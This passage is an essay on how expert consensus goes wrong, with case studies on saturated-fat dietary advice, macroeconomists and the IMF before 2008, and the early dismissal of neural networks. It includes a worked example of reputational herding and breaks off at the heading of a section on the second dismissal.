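The largest test of a low-fat diet was the Women's Health Initiative, which enrolled nearly 50,000 postmenopausal women. Researchers coached some of them to get only 20% of their calories from fat. When the heart results came out in 2006, these women had done no better than the rest, and those who already had heart disease had done worse. This is strong evidence against general advice to cut total fat, but weak evidence about saturated fat. The Cambridge epidemiologist Nita Forouhi points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review study looking at saturated fat intake* that the women also cut unsaturated fats and replaced fat with carbohydrates. Their LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, fell by only about 4 milligrams per deciliter, or a few percent.

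The Minnesota Coronary Survey tested saturated fat more directly. Researchers changed the meals of 9,057 patients in mental hospitals and a nursing home, so that half got 9% of their calories from saturated fat and half got 18%. The trial ended in 1973, but the main results did not appear until 1989. In 2016 Christopher Ramsden and colleagues re-analyzed the trial and combined it with four others that replaced saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. They found no benefit. Deaths from coronary disease were 13% higher on the polyunsaturated-fat diets, but the margin of error ran from 17% lower to 54% higher.

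Ramsden and colleagues had re-analyzed another old trial, the Sydney Diet Heart Study, in 2013. It involved 458 men who had recently had a heart attack or similar emergency. One group got 9.3% of its calories from saturated fat and 15.4% from polyunsaturated fat, while the other got 13.5% from saturated fat and 8.4% from polyunsaturated fat. Yamada and colleagues count it as one of the two trials with the worst results for the diet.

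Single trials give conflicting results, so reviewers pool them. The Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical research, has done so repeatedly. Tierney correctly cited its 2001 review as finding that low-fat diets had no significant effect on mortality, but he left out that it also found 16% fewer heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events. *Revisiting the Evidence Underlying Dietary Recommendations on Saturated Fats and Cardiovascular Disease* (Mansfeldt, Abodi and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures, along with those of Cochrane's 2020 update. *Effect of Interventions Aimed at Reducing or Modifying Saturated Fat Intake* (Steen, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) pooled the most participants.

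The table shows the risk for people who cut down on saturated fat, relative to those who did not. A figure of 0.90 would mean 10% fewer cases. If the range in brackets includes 1, the result could be due to chance.

| Review | Trials | Participants | Deaths from any cause | Heart attacks or cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, 2020 | 15 | 56,675 | 0.96 (0.90–1.03) | All cardiovascular events: 0.83 (0.70–0.98) |
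| Yamada and colleagues, 2025 | 9 | 13,532 | 1.01 (0.89–1.14) | Heart attacks: 0.85 (0.71–1.02) |
| Steen and colleagues, 2025 | 17 | 66,337 | 0.96 (0.88–1.06) | Non-fatal heart attacks: 0.86 (0.70–1.06) |

The reviewers drew very different conclusions from these similar numbers. Yamada and colleagues wrote that doctors cannot at present recommend cutting saturated fat to prevent heart disease. They left out the Women's Health Initiative because it tested total fat. Two-thirds of their participants came from the Minnesota trial. The Cochrane result is the only one in the table that chance does not easily explain, but it disappears in an analysis limited to trials whose participants actually ate less saturated fat. But the Cochrane reviewers also found larger benefits in trials where cholesterol fell further, as the original theory predicts.

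What people eat instead of saturated fat seems to matter a good deal. Steen and colleagues found that non-fatal heart attacks fell by 25% (range 1% to 42%) when people replaced it mainly with polyunsaturated fat. The size of the benefit also depends on their initial risk. If 2% of one group and 20% of another would otherwise have a heart attack in the next five years, a 25% reduction would spare five people in every thousand in the first group and fifty in the second. Steen and colleagues concluded that people at low risk get little or no benefit over five years, while those at high risk may get an important one.

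Forouhi objects that five years may be too short to see the benefit in healthy people, whose arteries narrow slowly. Tom Sanders, a nutritionist at King's College London, adds that most of the trials were done in the 1960s and 1970s and were too small to detect an effect in people at average risk. Both have a point, but their objections are reasons to keep the question open and can't justify the "no doubt" of 1984.

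Mansfeldt and colleagues examined 31 reviews of trials or observational studies. Their team includes Nina Teicholz, a journalist and longtime critic of the official advice, and Ronald Krauss, who once led the Heart Association's work on dietary guidelines. Most of the reviews showed no significant link between saturated fat and heart disease, but replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat generally looked beneficial. Many of the reviews probably draw on the same studies, and Mansfeldt and colleagues warn against counting them as 31 separate pieces of evidence.

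The general claim against total fat has therefore failed, and so has the related claim that fat causes cancer. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences report compared researchers who doubted the cancer claim to people who had denied that smoking causes lung cancer. Fifteen years later, an international expert report found neither convincing nor probable evidence for it. A narrower claim against saturated fat survives, which is that people at high risk can probably prevent some heart attacks by replacing it with polyunsaturated fat. We still don't know whether healthy people gain much by doing so.

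### Where American guidelines now stand

American officials have withdrawn some of the old advice. In 2005 they replaced the 30% ceiling on total fat with a range of 20 to 35%. A decade later they dropped their limit of 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day, though they still advised people to eat as little of it as possible.

The official limit on saturated fat remains in place, even under a government that dislikes it. Food Tank's *New Dietary Guidelines Focus on Reducing Processed Foods and Promoting Whole Foods* (2026) explains that officials kept the limit at 10% of calories in the guidelines for 2025 to 2030 and called for more research. Yet when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., presented those guidelines in January 2026, he announced, "We are ending the war on saturated fats." For someone who eats 2,000 calories a day, the limit is about 22 grams, roughly the amount in three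 tablespoons of butter.

The advice about particular foods changed more. The guidelines now favor full-fat dairy over low-fat, and list butter and beef tallow as options for cooking. The American Heart Association fears that people who follow the advice on red meat will exceed the limit on saturated fat (Howard, Dillinger and Luhby, 2026, *New US dietary guidelines urge less sugar, more protein*). It still recommends low-fat dairy.

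### How far herding explains the failure

Tierney describes the episode as an information cascade that started with Keys. In his account, doctors cannot keep up with all the research, so they defer to an expert who sounds confident, and other doctors then follow them. He argues that skeptics also had to fear for their careers once official bodies had taken a side. The economist Timur Kuran calls this a "reputational cascade", a form of reputational herding. Tierney took most of his history from Taubes, so their accounts are not independent. Taubes was also promoting a rival theory, that carbohydrates are to blame for obesity and disease. According to Tierney, Taubes acknowledged that this theory was unproved and that the fashion for low-carbohydrate diets could be another mistaken cascade.

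A cascade does seem to have occurred among doctors outside the field. At a Senate hearing, McGovern cited a survey in which 92% of "the world's leading doctors" had endorsed low-fat recommendations. Ahrens answered that most of them did not work on the subject and knew about it only secondhand. If he was right, their endorsements added little to the opinions of the few specialists they were following.

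The specialists themselves did not behave like people in a cascade, since they could see one another's data and still disagreed. Historians who have gone through the medical journals find them openly arguing about the same issues from the 1950s to the early 1980s. George Mann, one of the fiercest critics, reported that Masai herders in East Africa had very low cholesterol although they ate a great deal of saturated fat. Keys answered that the Masai were often half-starved and might have evolved a way to suppress their own production of cholesterol. In 1977 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published Mann's declaration that the whole theory was dead, and then a rebuttal in which the Heart Association's nutrition committee admitted that the proof was not unequivocal.

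Official endorsement made this disagreement hard for outsiders to see. A majority of Hegsted's panel did favor something like the Senate goals, but an official body has to issue one recommendation, and the next body can cite it without reopening the dispute. The advice also covered more people at each stage, from patients at high risk in 1961 to every American over two in 1984, without trials testing it on the people added. In 1977 the nutritionist John Rivers observed in the *Lancet* that Mann's colleagues could call him a heretic because expert gatherings had turned the theory into national policy, not because the evidence was unchallengeable.

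Some of those who gave the advice also had a reason unrelated to following others. Hegsted thought Americans should ask "why not" change their diet, since he saw possible benefits and no risks. Rifkind argued that telling people nothing would have consequences too. If a diet is harmless and might save lives, it makes sense to recommend it before it is proven to work. The weak point of this argument was the assumption that the diet was harmless, which Ahrens's panel had questioned in 1969. As Americans cut down on fat, they ate more carbohydrates, and the obesity rate rose from 14% to more than 22% in about two decades, though nobody has shown that the advice caused this.

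Shared evidence could also have misled everyone at once. Keys and others were trying to explain a postwar epidemic of heart disease, but government statisticians told Taubes that the epidemic was an illusion. More Americans were living long enough to have heart attacks, and doctors were recording causes of death differently. One change in the official categories raised the recorded coronary death rate among white men by about 20% between 1948 and 1949. Terence Kealey, in Cato Unbound's *Putting Nutrition Claims to the Test*, believes the epidemic was real and notes that heart attacks fell by 75% between 1970 and 2010 while Americans were eating less saturated fat. He doesn't think the decline proves the dietary-fat theory, but anyone watching the figures could easily have concluded that the advice was working.

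Other critics blame the sugar industry, which paid Harvard nutrition scientists in the 1960s, when both sugar and fat were under suspicion. The historians Johns and Oppenheimer reject this explanation in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018). They worked from archives and interviews and found "no 'smoking gun'", according to the CUNY School of Public Health's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018). They argue that extensive research had already led scientists close to NIH and the Heart Association to suspect fat by the 1960s. Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues, whose work the two historians were criticizing, replied in *The sugar industry’s influence on policy* (2018) that the historians had relied on press coverage instead of their published papers. Even if the payments influenced the scientists, they can't have started the consensus. Hegsted,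 one of the recipients, had published his work on fat and blood cholesterol two years before he received the money, according to the Reason Foundation's *The Reality Behind the ‘Big Sugar’ Conspiracy Theory*.

Herding therefore explains little of the specialists' suspicion of saturated fat, which rested on evidence they could show one another. It explains more of officials' certainty in extending the advice to all fats and all people, and it helps explain why they kept the advice despite contrary evidence. A pure cascade should have weakened when the negative studies appeared in the early 1980s, but by then institutions had committed themselves. The Surgeon General's Office even tried to stop the *Journal of the American Medical Association* from publishing a study it had funded. In that study, the epidemiologist Warren Browner calculated that cutting fat, if it worked as promised, would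 lengthen the average life by three or four months. The journal published the paper in 1991.

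## Confidence among macroeconomists before 2008: the cost of disagreeing alone

From the mid-1980s to 2007, a period economists called the Great Moderation, rich countries had fewer and milder recessions than before, and their inflation became steadier. In his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Robert Lucas said that his profession had solved the problem of preventing depressions "for all practical purposes". Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in a 2004 speech that better monetary policy deserved much of the credit for the Great Moderation. In August 2008 Olivier Blanchard, who was about to become chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, wrote that "the state of macro is good". A month later the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the world entered its worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

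Economists had good evidence from the figures that recessions had become milder. They had much less evidence that financial innovation made banks safer or that a major crisis in a rich country was unlikely, though both beliefs were common. Innovation was supposed to make banks safer by letting them bundle their mortgages into securities and sell them, so that many investors would share any losses. Many economists did worry about a crisis, but they expected foreigners to stop financing America's trade deficit and the dollar to crash, whereas investors bought dollars for safety when the crisis came.

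### Rajan's warning

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told a Federal Reserve conference at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that financial innovation might have made the world more vulnerable. He said that bankers and fund managers had growing incentives to take risks, which low interest rates strengthened. He warned that if confidence failed, banks might stop lending to one another and run out of cash. He also argued that fund managers copied one another's investments to avoid doing worse than their peers. He asked officials to prepare for a downturn that he considered improbable but very costly.

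The conference honored Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as the Fed's chairman, and several prominent speakers attacked Rajan's paper. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called its premise "largely misguided". Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, was one of the few who defended Rajan.

The IMF put the speech on its website, but its staff did not follow it up in their research or main publications. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) gives several explanations that evaluators heard. The most common was that staff thought financial markets were inherently stable and a crisis therefore improbable. Some said that others at the IMF resented Rajan taking the lead on financial questions. Neither explanation involves a fear of disagreeing with colleagues, though people may be reluctant to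 admit to such a fear.

### Why it can be safer to be wrong together

The standard model of reputational herding comes from Scharfstein and Stein (1990). *Herd Behavior and Investment* shows that a manager who worries about his reputation may copy other managers' investments even when he has good information of his own. The same reasoning applies to forecasters. The example below adds numbers to the simplified version of the model in *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011).

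Two forecasters, Ann and Ben, must each announce whether a crisis is coming. Before they see any evidence, a crisis is as likely as not. Each forecaster has a 50% chance of being able, and neither knows his or her own ability. An able forecaster's private evidence is right 80% of the time, and a poor forecaster's is right 50% of the time. If both are able, they always receive the same evidence, because they are looking at the same real features of the economy, but that evidence can mislead them both. If at least one is poor, their errors are independent.

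Ann gives her forecast first, and Ben hears it before giving his. Their clients later see whether a crisis happened, and use the two forecasts to judge how able each forecaster is. Ann and Ben care only about this judgement.

Suppose the clients expect both forecasters to report their evidence honestly, and Ben turns out to be wrong while Ann is right. They can't both be able, or they would have agreed. That leaves three possibilities:

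- Ben is able and Ann is not, with probability ¼ × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.025.
- Ann is able and Ben is not, with probability ¼ × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- Neither is able, with probability ¼ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

Ben's chance of being able is therefore 0.025 out of 0.1875, or 13%. The same method gives the other results.

| How the forecasts turn out | Clients' estimate that Ben is able |
|---|---|
| Both right | 65% |
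| Ben right, Ann wrong | 53% |
| Both wrong | 46% |
| Ben wrong, Ann right | 13% |

Ben's reputation barely suffers if he and Ann make the same error, since able forecasters do sometimes err together, but an error he makes alone ruins it. Being right alone also helps his reputation less than being right with Ann, because any disagreement is a sign that at least one of them is not able.

Suppose Ann announces that there will be no crisis, but Ben's evidence points to one. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so he thinks a crisis is 50% likely. His expected reputation is 33% if he reports his evidence (the average of 53% and 13%) and about 56% if he copies Ann (the average of 65% and 46%), so he copies her.

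The clients can also work out that Ben would agree with Ann whatever his evidence was. Once they do, they learn nothing from his agreement and still think he has a 50% chance of being able. He still prefers this to 33%. If Ben had further private evidence of a crisis, he would not speak up until he was about 92% sure.

Anyone who spoke after Ben would learn only Ann's evidence, so they would be in the same position as Ben. In the cascade model, the second person in this position would toss a coin. Concern for reputation makes him copy Ann instead, so the herd can start one person earlier.

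Scharfstein and Stein thought that this result depended on able forecasters making the same errors. If their errors were independent, clients would judge Ben only by whether he was right, and he would have no reason to prefer Ann's answer when he thought the odds were even. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this holds only in a special case, which in this example is when a crisis initially seems exactly as likely as not. If everyone initially thinks there is a 60% chance of no crisis, Ben will copy Ann's reassuring forecast even when errors are independent. His evidence and hers cancel out, which returns him to 60%, and he gains most by forecasting the more likely outcome.

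A more troubling consequence of their argument is that forecasters who worry about their reputations can all fail to warn of a rare event, such as a crisis, without copying one another. If Ann starts out more than 65% sure that there will be no crisis, she will ignore her own evidence of one, even if she speaks first. Suppose a crisis initially has a 5% chance. Evidence pointing to one would raise this to about 9%, and reassuring evidence would lower it to about 3%. Letting Ann announce a probability wouldn't help. If she said 9%, clients would know that her evidence had pointed to a crisis, and they would think less of her when no crisis came, as she expects.

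When forecasters know how good they are, Ottaviani and Sørensen explain, those confident of their ability have reason to set themselves apart, and some less able ones then contradict their predecessors to look confident too. Dissent can therefore be as uninformative as agreement. Rajan was a professor at the University of Chicago who had won a prize for the best finance researcher under 40. He probably had less to lose by being wrong alone than a junior economist at the IMF did.

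### Groupthink, deference and silence at the IMF

The IMF monitors its member countries' economies and is supposed to warn them of risks. Its Independent Evaluation Office studied how well it had done so between 2004 and 2007, reading internal and published documents and questioning IMF staff, board members, national officials and people at private financial firms. The evaluators asked whether staff had noticed the growing dangers and told member countries about them. They did not blame staff for failing to predict when the crisis would come or how large it would be.

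IMF staff had mostly been reassuring. In April 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked, they wrote that a weaker housing market would probably have only a limited effect on the financial sector. They praised light regulation in the United States and Britain, and urged Germany and Canada to make their banks more innovative and profitable. Iceland's banks grew from about 100% of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000%, yet in 2007 staff called its economic prospects "enviable". The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* did list many of the risks that later caused trouble, but in general terms and alongside a cheerful overall outlook.

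The IMF Independent Evaluation Office blamed "a high degree of groupthink", among other causes. Citing Irving Janis, it described the staff as a cohesive group of macroeconomists who did not question their shared belief that markets would discipline banks. This is a loose use of his term, as it was for Iraq. But in the spring of 2005 a member of the executive board warned that the favorable assessment described "the calm before the storm". That autumn one of the IMF's own departments observed that the most damaging bubbles had lasted long enough for almost all institutions to believe in a "new paradigm". Outsiders who read the IMF's main public messages would not have known about these objections.

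A second cause was what the evaluators called "intellectual capture". IMF staff were reluctant to challenge officials in rich countries, who had better data on their banks and employed many highly qualified economists. The IMF's views on the United States usually matched those of the Federal Reserve. This deference looks more like a cascade than reputational herding. A government that took the IMF's agreement as independent confirmation of the Fed's opinion was counting that opinion twice.

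The evidence of reputational herding is more direct. Several senior staff members told the evaluators that strongly contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Staff also said that nobody suffered for an assessment that agreed with the prevailing view, even if it proved wrong. Ben faces almost exactly these incentives. Many staff thought they could criticize the governments with the largest shares in the IMF only so far, and expected management to side with those governments in a dispute. According to the evaluators, American officials did not openly press the IMF to change its conclusions, but staff often censored themselves anyway.

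The IMF's treatment of rich countries fits these accounts. Since 2001 it had run a regular exercise to find which emerging economies were at risk of a crisis. By September 2007 the exercise had rated as vulnerable every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF program. Some senior staff and board members had suggested including rich countries as early as 2003 or 2004, but the IMF left them out. Some senior staff told the evaluators that informing those governments would have been uncomfortable. When staff later applied a new version of the exercise to data available in 2006, it gave high risk ratings to the United States, Britain and Iceland, although its designers knew by then what kind of crisis to look for.

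The obvious weakness of this testimony is that someone who missed the crisis has a motive to say he was afraid to speak, just as intelligence analysts had a motive to deny that anyone had pressured them over Iraq. The evaluators checked their sources against one another and treated agreement as confirmation. Agreement is confirmation only if the sources are independent, and by 2010 IMF employees had been discussing the crisis for years. The documents are better evidence because people wrote them before they knew the outcome. They confirm that the IMF received warnings and did not act on them, but they can't show how many people kept doubts to themselves.

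In their formal reply, the IMF staff accepted that they had failed to warn of the crisis but disputed groupthink as the reason, calling it "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had arguably considered contrarian views and wrongly judged them weaker than the much larger body of evidence on the other side. Their reports on the United States and Britain, they said, had mentioned many of the weaknesses that later mattered, but they had misjudged how dangerous these were to the whole financial system. They also pointed out that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis too. The people the evaluators praised for foreseeing it were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, much like the staff themselves.

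The staff have a good point about the other experts. Fear for one's career at the IMF can't explain why people who worked elsewhere made the same mistake, though they may have faced similar incentives. The staff are less convincing when they blame missing data. They did lack information about what individual banks owned and owed, and without it they could hardly tell whether the new securities were spreading risk or concentrating it. That might have justified saying nothing about the securities, but as the evaluators observe, the staff praised them for spreading risk.

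### What the Federal Reserve's transcripts show

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, releases full transcripts of its meetings after about five years. They record what officials told one another in private, so they can help show whether officials had doubts they did not express in public.

The sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, used the transcripts to investigate why the committee was so slow to recognize the crisis. Their earlier working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, reported that members showed surprisingly little awareness of a serious economic meltdown even after Lehman Brothers collapsed. The sociologists attribute this to how macroeconomists are trained to think. Members discussed falling house prices, risky mortgages and the securities built from them as separate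 subjects, and their usual theories gave them no reason to connect the three. Members also tended to interpret troubling facts favorably.

Other evidence suggests that economists paid little attention to finance. Golub, Kaya and Reay reported in a VoxEU column that only 12 of the 14,253 Fed documents they searched, published between 1998 and 2008, mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-collapse in 1998 had alarmed the Fed so much that it arranged a rescue. The main models economists used to discuss policy at the time represented financial markets only crudely. In 2009 Blanchard admitted that until recently he had thought banks and other financial intermediaries were "of relatively little importance" to booms and recessions.

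If Fligstein and colleagues are right, the committee's members were not hiding doubts from one another. Like the radiologists who read the same faulty scan, economists who learn the same theories can overlook the same danger without copying one another. Herding may have helped those theories dominate the field, but transcripts from the 2000s can't show whether it did.

The Federal Reserve's policy committee was not unanimous once the crisis had begun. Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts* judges that five people in the meetings broadly understood the situation. It also praises William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, for presentations that directed members' attention to the right problems. So at least some of the others heard the case for alarm from colleagues and were slow to accept it.

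### Evidence of sincere belief

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), the economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong examined the personal home purchases and sales of 400 managers who worked with mortgage securities to learn what they believed about house prices. If the managers had known that prices were about to fall, they should have sold their homes or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups bought more housing near the peak. They did no better in their own housing decisions than lawyers or financial analysts who had nothing to do with housing.

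These managers apparently believed what their industry was telling its customers. That is evidence against the idea that they privately expected a crash and kept quiet to protect their careers, but it is consistent with a cascade, in which people sincerely believe the answer they copy. The managers were not macroeconomists, though they had more reason than most macroeconomists to study the mortgage market closely.

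Three economists at the Federal Reserve, Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, argued in 2012 that borrowers and investors had made reasonable decisions given what they believed about house prices. They cited calculations published in 2005 by analysts at Lehman Brothers, who correctly foresaw that securities made from risky mortgages would suffer very large losses if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. But the analysts called that fall in prices a "meltdown" and gave it a probability of only 5%. Their estimate did not look foolish, because average national house prices had not fallen that far since the Great Depression.

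This defense is stronger for 2004 than for 2006. By mid-2006, newspapers and magazines across America were reporting that a housing bubble was bursting. An economist who believed them could still have expected an ordinary recession rather than a banking collapse. IMF staff made this mistake about Britain when they warned that falling house prices might reduce consumer spending but did not examine the effect on banks.

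Economists are also bad at predicting recessions in general. Prakash Loungani, an economist at the IMF, found that private forecasters had predicted only two of the 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s a year in advance. In Project Syndicate's *The Regulatory Confidence Cycle*, the legal scholar Mark Roe argues that regulators usually underestimate financial risk and that the Fed's leaders before 2008 were not unusual in this.

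This record fits both honest ignorance, since recessions are rare and hard to foresee, and Ann's refusal to warn of an unlikely crisis despite having some evidence for it. A single missed crisis isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, though statistical tests on many individual forecasts can help. The case for reputational herding is strongest inside the IMF, where people described the penalties for dissent. For economists as a whole, a shared theory that left out banks, and that seemed to work for two decades, explains at least as much as reputational herding does.

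The evaluators recommended that the IMF more readily emphasize risks in the largest economies, even if some of its warnings proved wrong. The staff feared that their colleagues would respond by routinely listing every conceivable risk, and that governments would then stop listening.

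## The dismissal of neural networks: funding and peer review as gatekeepers

A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modeled on brain cells, that send signals to one another. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and sends a signal if the total is high enough. Researchers train the network on examples, adjusting the weights when it gets one wrong, rather than writing rules for the task. Today's chatbots run on neural networks, but most AI researchers have twice dismissed the approach.

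The first dismissal of neural networks began in the mid-1960s, hardened after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the book *Perceptrons* in 1969, and lasted until the mid-1980s. The second ran from the mid-1990s to 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Supporters of neural networks blame gatekeeping for both, because people who favored other methods controlled much of the research money and decided which papers conferences accepted. Gatekeepers can stop researchers from producing contrary evidence at all, whereas analysts of Iraq's weapons had such evidence and explained it away.

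### What *Perceptrons* proved

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, the best-known early neural network, with money from the US Navy. After a press event in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected its machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Minsky and Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), favored symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit rules for manipulating symbols. They set out to prove what a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights could not do.

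The simplest example is a unit with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. With both weights set to 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it can compute "and". But it cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. To do so, it would have to meet four conditions:

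- When both inputs are 0, the output is 0, so *t* ≥ 0.
- When only the first input is 1, the output is 1, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- When only the second input is 1, the output is 1, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- When both inputs are 1, the output is 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

The second and third conditions imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training can't find them.

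An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this "hidden" unit computes "and", as above, and sends its signal to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives both inputs directly, with weights of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total reaching the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
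| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, shows that researchers knew about the limits of single-layer networks by 1961. A review published that year used XOR to illustrate them and suggested adding layers.

Minsky and Papert proved more general limits on perceptrons. The perceptrons they studied had fixed detectors, each of which took input from part of an image, and one layer of adjustable weights that combined the detectors' signals. To tell whether the number of black dots in an image is odd or even, which is XOR extended to many inputs, such a perceptron needs at least one detector that takes input from the whole image. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors that take input from more points as the image gets larger. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks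 easily.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could compute. They had no such proof for networks with several layers, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970 that Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception, and that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated a first step as the finished design. Rosenblatt had never claimed that the single-layer machine was enough. In 1962 he had published a list of its unsolved problems, including its difficulty in separating a figure from its background.

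### How the first dispute ended

Three American groups led the early work on neural networks. Two of them had given up by the time *Perceptrons* appeared.

Bernard Widrow and his students at Stanford University had a reliable way to train one layer of weights. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding one for several layers. Around 1965 he began to apply the single-layer method to antennas and telephone lines, where it worked very well, and it eventually became a standard part of modems.

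A separate group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) got stuck on the same problem as its money ran out. It hired one of Minsky's former students to teach its members LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and proposed to build a mobile robot. According to Charles Rosen, one of the group's leaders, the group needed 18 months to two years to persuade the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to pay for the robot, partly because some of the people it had to convince disliked perceptrons.

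Rosenblatt carried on. He was working on a machine that would see, hear and speak, but he could not get the money to build it on the scale he wanted. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

His main backer, the Office of Naval Research, usually gave small grants. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, recalled that it could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, and that most of this went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA gave the money without formal competitive review or a requirement for specific results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT and later returned there to run an ARPA-funded project that included Minsky's group.

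ARPA seems to have held neural networks and symbolic AI to different standards. Denicoff thought that Rosenblatt failed to attract large sums because "he wasn't offering a large pay-off" in practical applications. Symbolic AI researchers did promise large payoffs, but many of their promises failed too. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function of an organization. However, symbolic AI had working programs that ran on digital computers, which were improving quickly. Early neural networks were often special-purpose machines that stored their weights as continuous physical quantities.

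Minsky and Papert were also competing for this money. Papert later acknowledged "some hostility" behind their research, and said they thought misleading practical applications of neural networks were using up funds and effort. Their book came out too late to have caused the decline of the mid-1960s, but their arguments had circulated for years before it and may have contributed.

People nevertheless came to believe that Minsky and Papert had proved neural networks a dead end. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that this "official" version helped justify symbolic AI's dominance, and that researchers rewrote it after neural networks revived in the 1980s. Minsky encouraged the first version in 1981, when he told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 but "our book put a stop to those".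 By 1988 Papert was complaining that AI researchers had used the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", when over half of it described what perceptrons could do.

Olazaran's evidence is more useful than his theory. He holds that a scientific theory's technical superiority can't explain why it wins a dispute, because the outcome of the dispute decides which theory counts as superior. Anyone who starts from this principle will find social causes behind both correct and mistaken conclusions, so the principle can't distinguish them. But he also interviewed members of all the main camps except Rosenblatt's own, along with two of the Navy officials who dealt with Rosenblatt. They spoke after the revival had shown that neural networks had promise. Widrow and the SRI researchers could easily have blamed hostile critics for their leaving the field, but they mainly blamed their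 own failure to train more than one layer.

### How gatekeeping sustains itself

An approach that gets little money produces few results, and its lack of results then becomes a reason to give it little money. Suppose two approaches are equally good, and each project has a 10% chance of a striking success. If a funder supports 90 projects that use the first approach and 10 that use the second, the first will produce nine successes on average and the second will produce one. Anyone who counts only the successes will think the first approach is nine times as good.

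A more careful funder would compare the success rates, but if each of the ten less favored projects has a 10% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that all ten will fail (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If the funder then stops supporting the second approach, no later success can correct the mistake. An approach that works only on a large scale is even more likely to be dropped, since small projects will keep failing however good the approach is.

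This makes gatekeeping more durable than a pure information cascade. A modest piece of contrary evidence can break a cascade, but someone needs the money to produce it. The same cycle also keeps money away from bad ideas, as it should, so we can't tell from its presence whether the gatekeepers are wrong.

The cycle can even supply arguments for the favored approach. In 1976 Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell cited as evidence for symbolic AI "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligence might work. By then neural networks had received very little funding for about a decade. The shortage did not extend to AI as a whole. Haigh found that the AI section of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Talented people were entering the field, but few of them worked on neural networks.

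In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin measured how established scientists affect entry into their fields by comparing the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar specialties whose leading figures had survived. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the specialty. Scientists who had never worked with the deceased published about 8% more, and these additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

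Few of these eminent scientists could block grants or papers when they died, so the economists think outsiders mostly stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, not because anyone had turned them down. Outsiders were slower to enter, however, when the scientist's former collaborators still had influence over funding and journals. The study is good evidence that incumbents deter newcomers, at least in the life sciences. But the effect is fairly small, and the study doesn't show that the incumbents were wrong.

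### The second dismissal

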